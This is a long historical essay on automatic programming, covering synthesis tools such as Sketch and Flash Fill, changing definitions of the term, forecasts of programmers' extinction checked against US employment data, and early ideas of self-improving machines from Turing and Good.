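SPIRAL, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere developed from the late 1990s, generates code for signal processing. Its main example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. SPIRAL uses mathematical rules to split a large transform into smaller ones, and the standard rule alone gives 4,862 ways to split a 1,024-point transform into two-point ones. All of them give the same result, so SPIRAL only needs to compare their speed. It generates code for some of them, times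 it on the user's computer and uses the results to decide what to try next. Intel later included code from SPIRAL in one of its libraries.

Armando Solar-Lezama's Sketch, from the mid-2000s, lets a programmer write most of a program and leave holes for the constants. Suppose she wants a fast way to find the rightmost 0 in a binary number and mark its position with a 1. She writes `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where `~` swaps 0s and 1s and `&` keeps the 1s that both sides share. She also supplies a slow version that is clearly correct. Two 32-bit holes allow about 18 billion billion combinations, but Sketch avoids trying them all:

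1. It looks for constants that work when x is 0, and might find 2 and 1.
2. It looks for an input on which this program and the slow version disagree, and finds x = 1.
3. It looks for constants that work on both inputs, and might find 0 and 1.
4. It finds no further disagreement and returns `~x & (x + 1)`.

An unlucky choice in step 3 would only add a few more rounds. The programmer has to know the general form of the answer, but Sketch works out the details that are easy to get wrong.

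NASA's Amphion applied deductive synthesis to a narrower problem than earlier theorem provers had attempted. It assembled FORTRAN programs from a library of subroutines for solar-system geometry. A planetary scientist drew a diagram of a problem, such as finding the angle of sunlight at the point on Jupiter closest to the Galileo spacecraft. Amphion translated the diagram into logic and extracted the sequence of subroutine calls from a proof. It generated more than 100 programs, only four of which took over three minutes of processor time.

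### Why success did not carry over

Flash Fill avoided an enormous search because it could solve each part of its output separately. When the output was "PS", the code that produced the P had no effect on the code that produced the S. Most programs can't be divided this way. In a payroll program, the tax depends on the gross pay, which depends on the overtime, so a tool can't check its tax step until the earlier steps are right.

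The makers of these tools also could not simply enlarge their languages. Going from 20 operations to 40 multiplies the number of ten-step programs by 1,024. Gulwani and colleagues saw a milder slowdown when they let spreadsheet programs look up values in tables, such as the price of an item. Plain-text tasks had taken under a tenth of a second on average. With table lookups, most tasks still took under a second, but the slowest took up to ten. A larger language also contains more wrong programs that fit an example, so the user may have to provide more examples.

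Each new field also needed expert work. Microsoft turned its methods into a library called PROSE, which produces a tool from any suitable language. But a developer still had to design the language, and PROSE relied on hand-written rankings. Amphion's main machinery didn't depend on the field, but each new field needed its own theory, a set of facts about its objects and subroutines. According to a NASA summary, *AMPHION*, building such a theory took several rounds of work and the combined expertise of specialists.

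In *A Formal Approach to Domain-Oriented Software Design Environments*, Lowry, Philpot and colleagues attributed their success to this narrowness. They wrote that Amphion avoided the explosion of possible proofs by using tactics designed for combining subroutines.

### Little notice outside the field

The makers of these tools mostly promised something specific, such as a parser for a given grammar or the shortest code for a small function, and delivered it, but few people outside the field noticed. In *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (1992), Granlund and Kenner found "little or no mention" of superoptimisation in the five years after Massalin's paper, though they considered it an important technique.

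Flash Fill was an exception. Microsoft's Office managers at first doubted it because it looked "too much like magic", but reviewers praised it before its release, and one called it "genius". They saw it as a convenient spreadsheet feature rather than a step towards replacing programmers. Microsoft has continued to develop the idea. *More on Formula by Example* (Solodkin, 2023) describes a newer Excel feature that recognises a pattern in the same way and offers a formula for the rest of the column.

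Researchers sometimes used the old name, "automatic programming". Gulwani's 2011 paper lists it among its subject categories, and *AMPHION*, by Lowry, Philpot and colleagues, has the subtitle "Automatic Programming for Scientific Subroutine Libraries". But programmers generally think of Yacc as a compiler tool and SPIRAL as a way to get a fast library.

Estimating the success rate of automatic programming from its famous predictions therefore misses most of these tools and gives too low a figure for narrow claims. Nobody has a reliable figure to replace it, because narrow tools that failed attracted even less attention than those that worked. It is more useful to check whether a new tool meets the three conditions. Flash Fill's success, for example, was not a good reason to expect the same for payroll programs, which meet none of them: the language is large, errors can depend on rare combinations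 of rules, and a clerk can't see at a glance that a tax figure is wrong.

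## How the meaning of automatic programming changed

In the early 1950s, people used "automatic programming" for aids much simpler than Yacc, which programmers now call a compiler tool. If people drop the phrase whenever a tool works, whatever they still call automatic programming will always look like a failure. Definitions from different years show that people did drop the phrase for tools that worked, but also that its meaning changed for other reasons.

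### From punched tape to language models

The earliest reported use of "automatic programming" is the least certain, because only David Parnas's account supports its 1940s date. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas, a software engineering specialist, wrote that the oldest paper he knew on the subject was by Saul Gorn, who worked at Aberdeen Proving Ground in the 1940s. The paper was secret for a while. According to Parnas, programmers of the time punched their own paper tape and read it by looking at the holes. Gorn proposed that they write short codes such as CLA and let the computer punch the holes. Programmers now call such a system an assembler.

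By 1954 this was routine. Adams and colleagues noted that MIT's Whirlwind had always converted letter codes into digits. Their list of newer techniques included libraries of subroutines and symbolic addresses, which let a coder name a storage location and leave the numbering to the machine. That May, more than 200 people attended a symposium on automatic programming that Hopper organised in Washington. History of Information's *Grace Hopper Organizes the First Symposium on Software* reproduces her remark that most of the techniques were less than a year old. The symposium's papers covered Speedcoding, which simplified the coder's instructions but left all the planning to people.

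A month later, a committee that included Hopper, Adams and Backus published a stricter definition in *First Glossary of Programming Terminology* (Adams, Backus and colleagues, 1954). The committee used "automatic coding" for compilers and for interpreters, which translate a program while it runs. It reserved "automatic programming" for techniques in which the computer helps to plan a problem as well as code it. Planning covered everything from asking the question to delivering the results, including the choice of numerical method and the layout of the printout. Neither Speedcoding nor, later, FORTRAN met this definition.

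This stricter definition did not last. Five years later, at an international conference, *Symposium on automatic programming* (Perlis, 1959) described the subject as turning "problem oriented command languages into machine language codes", which is what a compiler does. Leavenworth and Sammet's mid-1970s survey, *An Overview of Nonprocedural Languages*, gave a different history, in which "automatic programming" originally meant using any language above machine code, and "automatic coding" came into use once people realised that coding was only part of the work. Both terms were in use by 1954, so people probably never used them consistently.

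In the 1970s the definition became more demanding. The Soviet computer scientist Andrei Ershov wrote in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* that automatic programming had begun as the translation of algorithms into machine code. It had then come to include working out an algorithm from a short description of a problem, provided the problem belonged to a fixed class. By the time he wrote, researchers wanted the machine to work without that restriction and to prove that its algorithm was correct.

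Researchers never quite stopped using the term "automatic programming", but Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, revived it among working programmers. Writing as antirez at the end of January 2026, he used it to mean writing software with a language model that the programmer directs according to her own idea of the software, sometimes down to how to write a particular function. He distinguished this from "vibe coding", a 2025 term he used for describing a program in general terms and accepting whatever the model writes. Bill Mill, another programmer, adopted "automatic programming" within days because he cared about the methods as well as the result.

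Sanfilippo's definition reverses the older one by applying "automatic programming" to a process that needs more human work than vibe coding. A researcher of the 1970s would have considered vibe coding closer to automatic programming, since the user says what they want and the machine does the rest.

The table applies these definitions to the engineer who wants the average of 100 test readings.

| Period | What people called automatic programming | What the engineer supplies |
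|---|---|---|
| 1940s, according to Parnas | Punching the tape from letter codes | Every instruction and address |
| 1954 | Simplified codes, symbolic addresses and subroutine libraries | Each operation in order, with names for the data |
| 1959 | Translation from a problem-oriented language | A formula and a loop |
| 1970s | Working out the algorithm from a description | A precise statement of what the average must include |
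| 2026 | Writing code with a language model under a person's direction | A request in English, then corrections |

### Parnas and missile defence

Parnas made his comments on automatic programming in an argument about nuclear weapons. In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative. Parnas served on its panel on battle-management computing until 28 June 1985, when he resigned and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software. One essay was about the hope that people would only have to write specifications and computers would produce the programs.

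Parnas replied that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". He argued that if the specification describes an algorithm, writing it is already programming, so little changes. If it does not, the computer has to find the algorithm, and the result is usually "woefully inefficient", which he considered impractical for a system with limited computing power and strict deadlines.

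He also doubted that automatic programming would make software much more reliable. Better languages had helped by reducing the detail a programmer handles, but he thought the languages of 1985 were already fairly good. People also made mistakes in specifications that did not describe algorithms.

For missile defence, he added an objection that applies however good the generator is. Nobody could know in advance how enemy warheads and decoys would behave, so nobody could write a trustworthy specification. Suppose the specification tells the system to ignore objects that slow down early in the upper atmosphere, because light decoys do so. An enemy who fits real warheads with something that increases drag will defeat every program that meets this specification. Nobody could discover such a mistake by testing the system under realistic conditions, and a short war would leave no time to correct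 it.

### "Nonprocedural" is a relative term

Leavenworth and Sammet, who worked at IBM, had found a similar pattern in the word "nonprocedural", which people later applied to 4GLs. They called it "an ever-moving target" because whether a statement counts as *what* the user wants or *how* to get it depends on what machines can already do.

Before FORTRAN, a programmer could have called the formula A = (B + C) * D + E * F nonprocedural, because no program could translate it as a single unit. FORTRAN made it ordinary code. Hardware also changes the boundary between procedural and nonprocedural. Languages once had to supply floating-point arithmetic, but language designers stopped giving it serious attention after computers had it built in. Leavenworth and Sammet therefore preferred the term "less procedural", which requires a comparison between two languages.

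In 1962 a committee of the organisation responsible for COBOL published the Information Algebra, which it intended to be a truly nonprocedural language for business data. The language's payroll example seemed to state only the desired result. But even a single equation implied that some steps had to come before others, and the committee very reluctantly accepted that "nonprocedural" was a relative term.

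English wording does not settle the question either. Leavenworth and Sammet gave the example of a request for the square roots of the primes between 3 and 95, printed in two columns, which no translator of their day could handle. They pointed out that someone could design a formal language that accepted exactly this sentence by matching patterns, much as Hopper's compiler accepted French verbs. FIND X SUCH THAT X² = 5 is worded as a goal, but in practice it calls a square-root routine. No routine could fulfill a request in the same style for positive whole numbers that violate Fermat's last theorem, because no such numbers exist.

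### Targets met and targets lowered

A definition can change because machines took over a task and people stopped finding it remarkable, or because machines could not do the task and researchers or vendors settled for an easier one. Later readers may overlook the success in the first case and mistake the failure for progress in the second. One way to tell the cases apart is to check whether people or machines now do the original task.

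Hardly anyone now translates formulas into machine instructions by hand, because compilers do it. Rich and Waters wrote in 1992 that nobody would call an assembler or a compiler automatic programming any more, although the term was quite appropriate in the 1950s. They thought FORTRAN was arguably a greater step forward than anything since. Parnas described the same effect in artificial intelligence, where people stop calling a program intelligent once they understand how it works.

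The compiler met the target for coding, but it counted as "automatic programming" only under the 1959 definition, which had dropped the 1954 committee's requirement that the computer help with planning.

4GLs met only part of their goal. Leavenworth and Sammet contrasted a request for everyone in a department who earns more than a certain amount with a request for those people's average salary. Most database systems of the time could answer the first, but the second left much more of the processing unstated. A line of SQL can now answer either request, and nobody calls that automatic programming. But 4GLs did not meet the larger target of building whole applications without programmers.

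The shift to programming assistants was mostly a lowering of the original goal. *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise* (Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers on knowledge-based software engineering began the 1980s hoping to do without programmers and ended up offering them support. People still did the original task of turning a client's needs into a working program. The Programmer's Apprentice team had openly aimed from the start only to assist programmers, so its project did not fail by that standard. But the wider field did lower its goal. In 1985, for example, Balzer assigned more of the work to people than his institute had planned in 1974.

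### Whether English is one more higher-level language

Parnas's thesis fits the tools that programmers were using in 1985. Assemblers, FORTRAN and ALGOL all let people write at a higher level than before. But he also called research on automatic programming "simply research in the implementation of higher-level programming languages", a much broader claim. If any input counts as a programming language, including a logical formula, a pair of examples or a conversation, no system could be a counterexample. The claim that automatic programming has never arrived also can't be refuted if people rename each success.

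The thesis needs a definition of a programming language that excludes some inputs. A reasonable one is that the rules of the language determine what a correct program does, though a compiler can still choose how to do it. For the request about prime numbers, the compiler could find all the primes before taking any square roots, or deal with one number at a time. The printed numbers would be the same either way, though Leavenworth and Sammet noted that the choice could greatly affect efficiency.

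A language model given the same request has to choose the output format as well as the order of work. There are 23 primes in the range, so "two columns" could mean one column for the primes and another for their roots, or one list of roots split into columns of 12 and 11. The request also doesn't specify the number of decimal places. Two correct-looking programs could therefore print different pages, and the user might not realize there was a choice until she saw one of them.

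The model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can yield different programs. antirez attributes what a vibe coder receives partly to the sampling that "happened to dominate in that run". He also reports, from experience and without measurements, that the same models give very different results depending on who guides them. A developer could remove much of the randomness by having the model always take its most likely next word, but the model would still have chosen the columns.

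The best objection to drawing a sharp line is that older languages also left some behaviour open. Leavenworth and Sammet discuss the statement A = B + DBL(B), where DBL doubles B and stores the new value. If B starts at 5, a translator that reads B before calling DBL gives 5 + 10 = 15, and one that calls DBL first gives 10 + 10 = 20. The difference between older languages and English requests is therefore one of degree. But programmers regard such ambiguity as a trap, and a language's designers can remove it by fixing the order, whereas nobody can write a rule that settles every question an English request leaves open.

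Mohammadi and colleagues describe two gaps in using a language model, one between what the user means and what she writes, and another between what she writes and how the model interprets it. A compiler leaves the first gap but mostly closes the second, so instructing a model in English is more like giving work to another programmer than like using a higher-level language. In a July 2026 post, Sanfilippo (antirez) similarly compares the person directing AI agents to Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project without reading every line of every contribution, and the agents to the maintainers who look after its parts.

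The difference narrows as instructions become more detailed. A user who specifies the columns, the decimal places and the method has written something close to a program, and Parnas's description fits again.

### Criteria that stay fixed

A fixed criterion would stop the relabelling if it specified what the machine must do and how much help it may get. The table takes three such criteria from past definitions and applies them to typical tools of each period.

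| Criterion | Compiler, about 1959 | 4GL, 1980s | Language-model agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer helps to plan as well as code (1954 glossary) | No | Yes, for reports and queries | Yes |
| It derives algorithms for problems of any class and proves them correct (Ershov) | No | No | It writes the algorithms, but usually without a proof |
| It serves people who cannot program, in any field, without human help (Rich and Waters) | No | Only for reports and small files | Only for some programs |

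Automatic programming has arrived by the oldest dated definition, since the 1954 committee asked only that the computer *help* with planning. For business reports, it arrived decades before language models, because a 4GL chose the order of work and laid out the page.

Rich and Waters's version is the hardest to meet. They offered its three features as a popular ideal that was probably unachievable, but the features also work as a test. Sanfilippo's two posts give mixed evidence on whether it has been met. He says that vibe coding lets people without technical skills build their own tools, but that good results on serious software require an expert's guidance.

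To settle the matter, someone could collect 100 requests from people in ten fields who cannot program, and publish them with a pass mark, say 90. No programmer would be allowed to see the code. After six months, the testers would count how many of the programs their users still relied on. The pass mark is arbitrary, but it would be published before anyone knew the result. The requests would also have to stay fixed, because people with better tools ask for larger programs, as Rich and Waters expected.

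## Forecasts of the end of the programmer and the employment record

The old forecasts can be checked against employment figures, however automatic programming is defined. Several forecasters predicted the end of programming as an occupation, and people have counted programmers in one way or another since the 1960s. But occupational titles have changed, so a falling count does not always mean that the work has disappeared.

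### What the forecasters predicted

In 1960, a year before his Heuristic Compiler, Herbert Simon wrote that it was "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become "all-powerful". The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whose company offers programming courses, quotes the sentence in *Learn the Language of Software* (2025) as an early version of today's advice not to learn programming.

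The sentence comes from *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, which Simon wrote for a symposium on what management would be like in 1985. He was answering the fear that programmers would become a powerful elite. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) describes how many managers shared that fear. In 1967 the consultant Thomas Whisler quoted an insurance executive who said decisions had moved from other department managers to the head of data processing.

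Simon's sentence can't be judged right or wrong on its own, because it compared two outcomes without saying how likely either was, and neither happened. If it means that programmers would be extinct by 1985, it was wrong. He also wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, which would have included programming, and that was wrong too. By 1986 he was asking which responsibilities people would have to keep. In *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent*, he pointed out that compilers do not solve the problem of converting an unstructured description of a situation into a structured one.

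In the early 1960s, General Electric claimed that its G-WIZ compiler would eliminate the need for programmers by letting managers write their own programs, according to Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process*. James Martin made a similar forecast in 1981, although he predicted computers without programmers, not the end of the occupation.

On 4 September 1987 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* ran the headline "Programming, a profession with no future". *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* reproduces the article, in which Ezra Ben-Kochav, a specialist, argued that programming was a shrinking part of every system. He said that fourth-generation languages, "artificial-intelligence languages" and application generators required much less professional knowledge and halved development time. He also cited American studies showing that fewer students were choosing computer science,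 which he attributed to falling demand for graduates.

Ben-Kochav was right about the students. US bachelor's degrees in computing fell from about 42,000 in 1986 to about 25,000 in the mid-1990s. But the number of jobs kept growing, so the students' choices were a poor guide to demand. The essay reports a similar fall in interest in its author's own computer science department in 2026. The headline gives no date for the end of the profession, so it can't be scored, though nothing in the next three decades supported it.

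In *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* (1992), the consultant Edward Yourdon predicted mass unemployment among American programmers by the end of the decade, mainly because companies could hire cheaper and better-organised programmers abroad. This did not happen, and in 1997 the US Department of Commerce reported a shortage of information technology workers. By then Yourdon had retracted his forecast in a second book.

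In 2004 Max Goff, in *The Extinction of the Programming Species*, compared programmers to blacksmiths and wrote that they would become as extinct "in relatively short order". Many American programmers were then worried about work moving to India, but Goff thought the cause would be a change in the nature of work everywhere. He gave no definite time frame either.

### Counting programmers

Employers were short of programmers when the earliest forecasts appeared. Speakers at a 1954 training conference noted that the United States had only about 2,000 mathematicians with doctorates in 1951, while computing already offered 2,000 to 4,000 jobs. System Development Corporation, which wrote the software for an American air-defence system, trained 7,000 programmers and analysts between 1956 and 1961. Ensmenger and Aspray report that by 1968 New York service bureaus were giving programming work to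 inmates of Sing Sing prison and promising them permanent jobs on release.

The counts below come from different surveys, which define the occupation differently.

| Year | Count | Who is included | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | At least 100,000 | US programmers, with 50,000 more needed | Industry estimate |
| 1970 | About 450,000 | All information technology workers | Census |
| 2000 | About 700,000 programmers and 700,000 developers | Full-time employees | Survey of households |
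| 2014 | About 4.6 million | All information technology workers | Census Bureau's yearly survey |
| 2019 | 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers | Full-time employees | Survey of households |
| 2019 | About 214,000 programmers | All jobs | Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), mainly from employers |
| 2024 | 121,200 programmers and about 1.7 million developers | All jobs | BLS, mainly from employers |

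The 1970 and 2014 figures come from the Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology* (2016). They include people who run and support computers, so they are much larger than any count of programmers, but they can be compared with each other, and they rose about tenfold over those 44 years. The 2000 figures and the first 2019 row come from the Current Population Survey, in which households describe their jobs and officials assign each job to an occupation.

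In the two rows for 2019, the household survey found twice as many programmers as the employer-based count, even though it included only full-time employees. Comparing the household figure for 2019 with the employer-based figure for 2024 suggests a fall of 71% in five years, but the employer-based figures alone give a fall of 43%.

Fortune reported that the 2024 figure was the lowest since 1980. That comparison is less reliable than the one with 2019 because occupational definitions changed several times between 1980 and 2024.

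### Programmers and developers

In the official classification, a computer programmer writes code to someone else's design, while a software developer works out what users need, then designs and builds the software. The division resembles the one between coding and programming in the 1950s. Employment has shrunk only among programmers, who have the narrower job.

Some of the change may be relabelling, with companies giving programmers the title of developer. In the household survey, the number of programmers fell by 275,000 between 2000 and 2019, while the number of developers rose by about a million. Even if every missing programmer had only changed title, relabelling would account for 27% of the increase in developers. Combined employment in the two occupations grew by about half, from 1.4 million to 2.1 million.

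*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* concludes that each wave of tools targeted the narrow job and missed the broad one, which is mostly deciding what to build. The employment figures fit this conclusion, but they do not show that tools caused the change. Companies also moved routine coding to other countries, as Yourdon had expected, which removed jobs from the American count without automating them.

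BLS projects that employment of developers, including software testers, will grow by 15% between 2024 and 2034, while employment of programmers will fall by about 6%. Both forecasts can be checked once BLS publishes its figures for 2034.

### Why cheaper programming can raise employment

A tool that halves the labour in each program may not halve the number of programmers, because people buy more programs when they cost less. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies the number of programs people buy by 2 to the power *e*. Each program now needs half the labour, so employment is multiplied by 2 to the power (*e* − 1).

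Suppose 100 programmers write 100 programs a year, and a tool then halves both the labour and the price of each one.

| Elasticity | Programs sold | Programmers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

Therefore, even if new tools halved development time, as Ben-Kochav claimed, his conclusion would not necessarily follow. The backlog of requests in the 1980s suggests plenty of unmet demand.

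The formula assumes that the price of a program falls in proportion to the labour needed to write it. If programmers' pay makes up only half the price, halving the labour cuts the price by a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 54% more programs, and employment drops from 100 programmers to 77. Keeping all 100 in work would require an elasticity of about 2.4. If the software company keeps the whole saving as profit, the price stays the same and half the programmers lose their jobs.

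Past growth in employment is also a poor measure of elasticity, because computers became cheaper as well as programming. Ensmenger notes that in the early 1960s new circuits increased computers' memory and speed about tenfold each, and that falling hardware costs let companies attempt more and larger applications. If the elasticity is 0.5, a tool that halves the labour and price of a program reduces 100 programmers to 71. But if cheaper computers also triple the demand for programs at every price, there will be 212. Someone who looked only at the total might wrongly conclude that the tool had more than doubled employment.

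Elasticity can also fall as people satisfy their most pressing needs. The economist James Bessen has described this in American cotton weaving. During the nineteenth century machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew, because people had owned few clothes and bought many more as prices fell. In the twentieth century demand grew more slowly than productivity, and employment declined. Demand for software may have more room to grow, since companies can use it for tasks that were previously too expensive to automate. Still, an elasticity above 1 in 1990 or today does not guarantee one above 1 in 2030. The calculation also assumes that each program still needs some human labour.

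### Kraft's deskilling thesis

The sociologist Philip Kraft thought that managers would keep programmers but simplify their work. In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), he argued that managers were deliberately deskilling programming by breaking it into simple parts that less skilled people could do for less money. He drew on Harry Braverman's history of factory work.

Structured programming was central to Kraft's argument. In this method, programmers build a program out of a few standard patterns, such as a choice or a loop, and avoid arbitrary jumps in the code. Kraft called it "the software manager's answer to the conveyor belt". He argued that standard parts let a few people plan while the rest write the pieces assigned to them, so managers could replace experienced programmers with younger ones.

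Dijkstra, a leading advocate of structured programming, attacked Kraft's thesis in *A book review* (1978), complaining that Kraft offered almost no evidence. He wrote that no software manager he had met would get rid of experienced programmers when competent people were so scarce, but admitted that he might never have met the average manager. He also looked up an article that Kraft had cited for the claim that hardware makers were bringing the replacement of most programmers closer, and said that no paragraph in it supported this.

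Dijkstra's explanation was that machines had taken over the clerical parts of programming and left the difficult parts to people. Society had meanwhile become more ambitious about what computers should do, so the profession as a whole needed more intellectual skill. Some older programmers with little formal training might lose their jobs because the work had become too hard for them rather than too easy.

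Ensmenger and Aspray agree with Kraft that many managers wanted to depend less on skilled programmers, but argue that he mistook the ideals in the management literature for what happened in offices. Joan Greenbaum, a contemporary of Kraft's, still defended the deskilling thesis in 1999. In 1971, the sociologist Enid Mumford had praised data processing as a field that had not accepted the philosophy of job simplifiers, but her study came too early to rule out later deskilling. Programmers could also resist unwelcome controls by leaving, and average turnover in the industry approached 25% a year.

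If managers had succeeded in deskilling programming, jobs would probably have shifted towards people who carry out someone else's design. The household survey shows the opposite shift after 2000. Developers also earn more than programmers, with a median of $133,080 in 2024 compared with about $99,000. The figures don't cover the 1970s, and deskilling could still happen within a job title, but they favour Dijkstra's account over Kraft's.

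### Young workers since 2022

Kraft expected employers to prefer young programmers because they were cheap, but recent evidence suggests that young people are having more trouble finding work than older people.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In the occupations most exposed to generative AI, employment of people in this age group fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations, while employment of older workers held steady or grew. In a revised version from November 2025, the relative fall was 16%.

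The researchers compared occupations within the same firm at the same time, which removes anything that made a whole firm hire fewer people. The fall was also larger where people mostly used AI to do a task for them than where they used it for help with their own work. Both results point towards AI, but several other things happened to software companies at about the same time:

- The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% in 2023, which made projects with distant profits less attractive.
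- Many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.
- Remote work made it harder to train beginners and easier to hire abroad.
- A tax change that took effect in 2022 made American companies spread the deduction for software development costs over five years.

The paper tests some of these explanations by excluding technology firms and, separately, occupations that people can do from home. The fall in young people's employment remained in both tests. This supports a broad effect of AI on young workers, but it is much weaker evidence about software developers, who can work from home and so are excluded from the second test. Comparing jobs within a firm does not rule out interest rates as the cause either, because higher rates may lead a company to cancel new software projects while it keeps hiring junior accountants.

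The fall began around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when companies could not yet hand whole programming tasks to AI systems. Something else probably started it, even if AI has since contributed.

The contrast between age groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because any slowdown in hiring affects the youngest group first. Suppose a company hires all its developers at 22 and none leave before 26. Each year, about a quarter of the developers aged 22 to 25 turn 26, and new recruits replace them. If the company had cut recruitment by 30% in late 2022 and dismissed nobody, this group would have been about 20% smaller by July 2025, while the number of older developers would not have fallen.

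The Budget Lab at Yale (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found no clear disruption in the mix of American occupations since ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the payroll study, because young developers make up such a tiny share of the workforce that a one-fifth drop in their number would hardly change the national mix.

Later hiring data should help distinguish between these explanations. If the decline was mainly due to high interest rates and earlier over-hiring, hiring of junior developers should recover as rates fall and companies finish cutting back. If AI is responsible, the gap between occupations more and less exposed to it should persist or widen as the tools improve, including at growing firms.

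## Self-improving machines before deep learning

Better tools have made programmers faster since the 1950s, and programmers have used the time saved to build better tools. A few researchers wanted machines to do both the programming and the tool-building. They forecast computers that would improve themselves, and some tried to build one.

### Learning, self-modification and recursive self-improvement

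Suppose a shop has a program that predicts next week's sales from last week's sales and the weather. The program could improve in several ways:

- Learning: it compares its predictions with the results and adjusts how much weight it gives to the weather. Its formula and code stay the same.
- Self-modification: it replaces part of its own code, for instance by adding a rule for public holidays.
- Recursive self-improvement: it also rewrites the code that searches for such changes, so that each change makes the next one easier to find.

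The shopkeeper might not notice the difference, because in each case the predictions get better without a programmer. One way to detect recursive self-improvement is to measure how much effort each successive gain takes. Suppose the first 10% improvement takes 100 hours of machine time. If each further 10% takes 80% as long as the last, the times are 100, 80 and 64 hours, and even an endless series would take only 500 hours in total, although some physical limit would stop it earlier. If each improvement instead takes 25% longer than the last, the tenth takes about 745 hours, so progress slows down even though the program is still modifying itself.

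### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage (roughly 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer correctly after five minutes.

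Turing thought the main problem was writing the program. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". At 300 working days a year, that comes to 900 million digits, close to the storage he had allowed.

Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had so little built-in mechanism that people could easily program something like it. A teacher would use rewards and punishments to make behaviours more or less likely, and would also give instructions in a symbolic language, because rewards alone convey very little information. Turing had tried this on one simple machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the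 experiment a real success.

Turing's child machine would mainly learn. He compared changes to its design with mutations, but the experimenter would judge them and could deliberately choose promising ones. The machine's basic rules of operation would stay fixed while education changed less fundamental ones. Elsewhere in the article he described self-modification, in which a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and change its programs to achieve some purpose better. He placed this in "the near future".

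No program met Turing's standard for the imitation game by 2000. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, interrogators judged the language model GPT-4.5, when told to adopt a humanlike persona, to be the human more often than they chose the real person. This was about 25 years later than Turing had forecast, and the model almost certainly needed far more storage than he had allowed.

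### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the best-known argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) finds the idea in an earlier paper by Good, from 1959, and quotes a 1951 remark by Turing that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

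Good packed the argument into a few sentences, which contain these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
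5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Gizmodo quotes the last step in full, including the often omitted condition that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs an extra assumption, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount. Turing had made a similar distinction using an atomic pile. Below a critical size, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, and above that size it keeps growing. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this sense, whereas Good assumed that it could.

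Good also compared the machine with a single person, but large teams design computers and test them in laboratories and factories. A machine that surpassed any one engineer might still not surpass the whole industry.

The argument does not cover how to build the first such machine. Good thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could make it ultraintelligent for about twice the cost. He judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good (1962) had conceded that programs had not yet produced much original thought, although one had found an elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, by treating the triangle and its mirror image as two matching triangles.

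### Forecasts of general AI, 1957 to 1967

Other researchers expected machines to reach human ability even sooner. The organisers of the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, which established artificial intelligence as a field, included machines that "improve themselves" among their aims. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of their problems in a summer. According to *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, the meeting produced no such dramatic advances.

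In 1957 Simon gave a speech he had written with Allen Newell, his main collaborator in AI research. It made four predictions for the next ten years, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces. Simon based them on a handful of programs, including one that proved theorems in logic and another that played checkers fairly well, and warned that successful examples were "still very few".

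Simon made his 1965 forecast in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT and one of the Dartmouth organisers, made the 1967 forecast in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*.

| Forecaster | Wording | Window closed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell (1957) | A computer "will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Missed |
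| Simon and Newell (1957) | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell (1957) | A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Unscoreable |
| Simon and Newell (1957) | "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about them | 1967 | Missed |
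| Simon (1965) | Machines will be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
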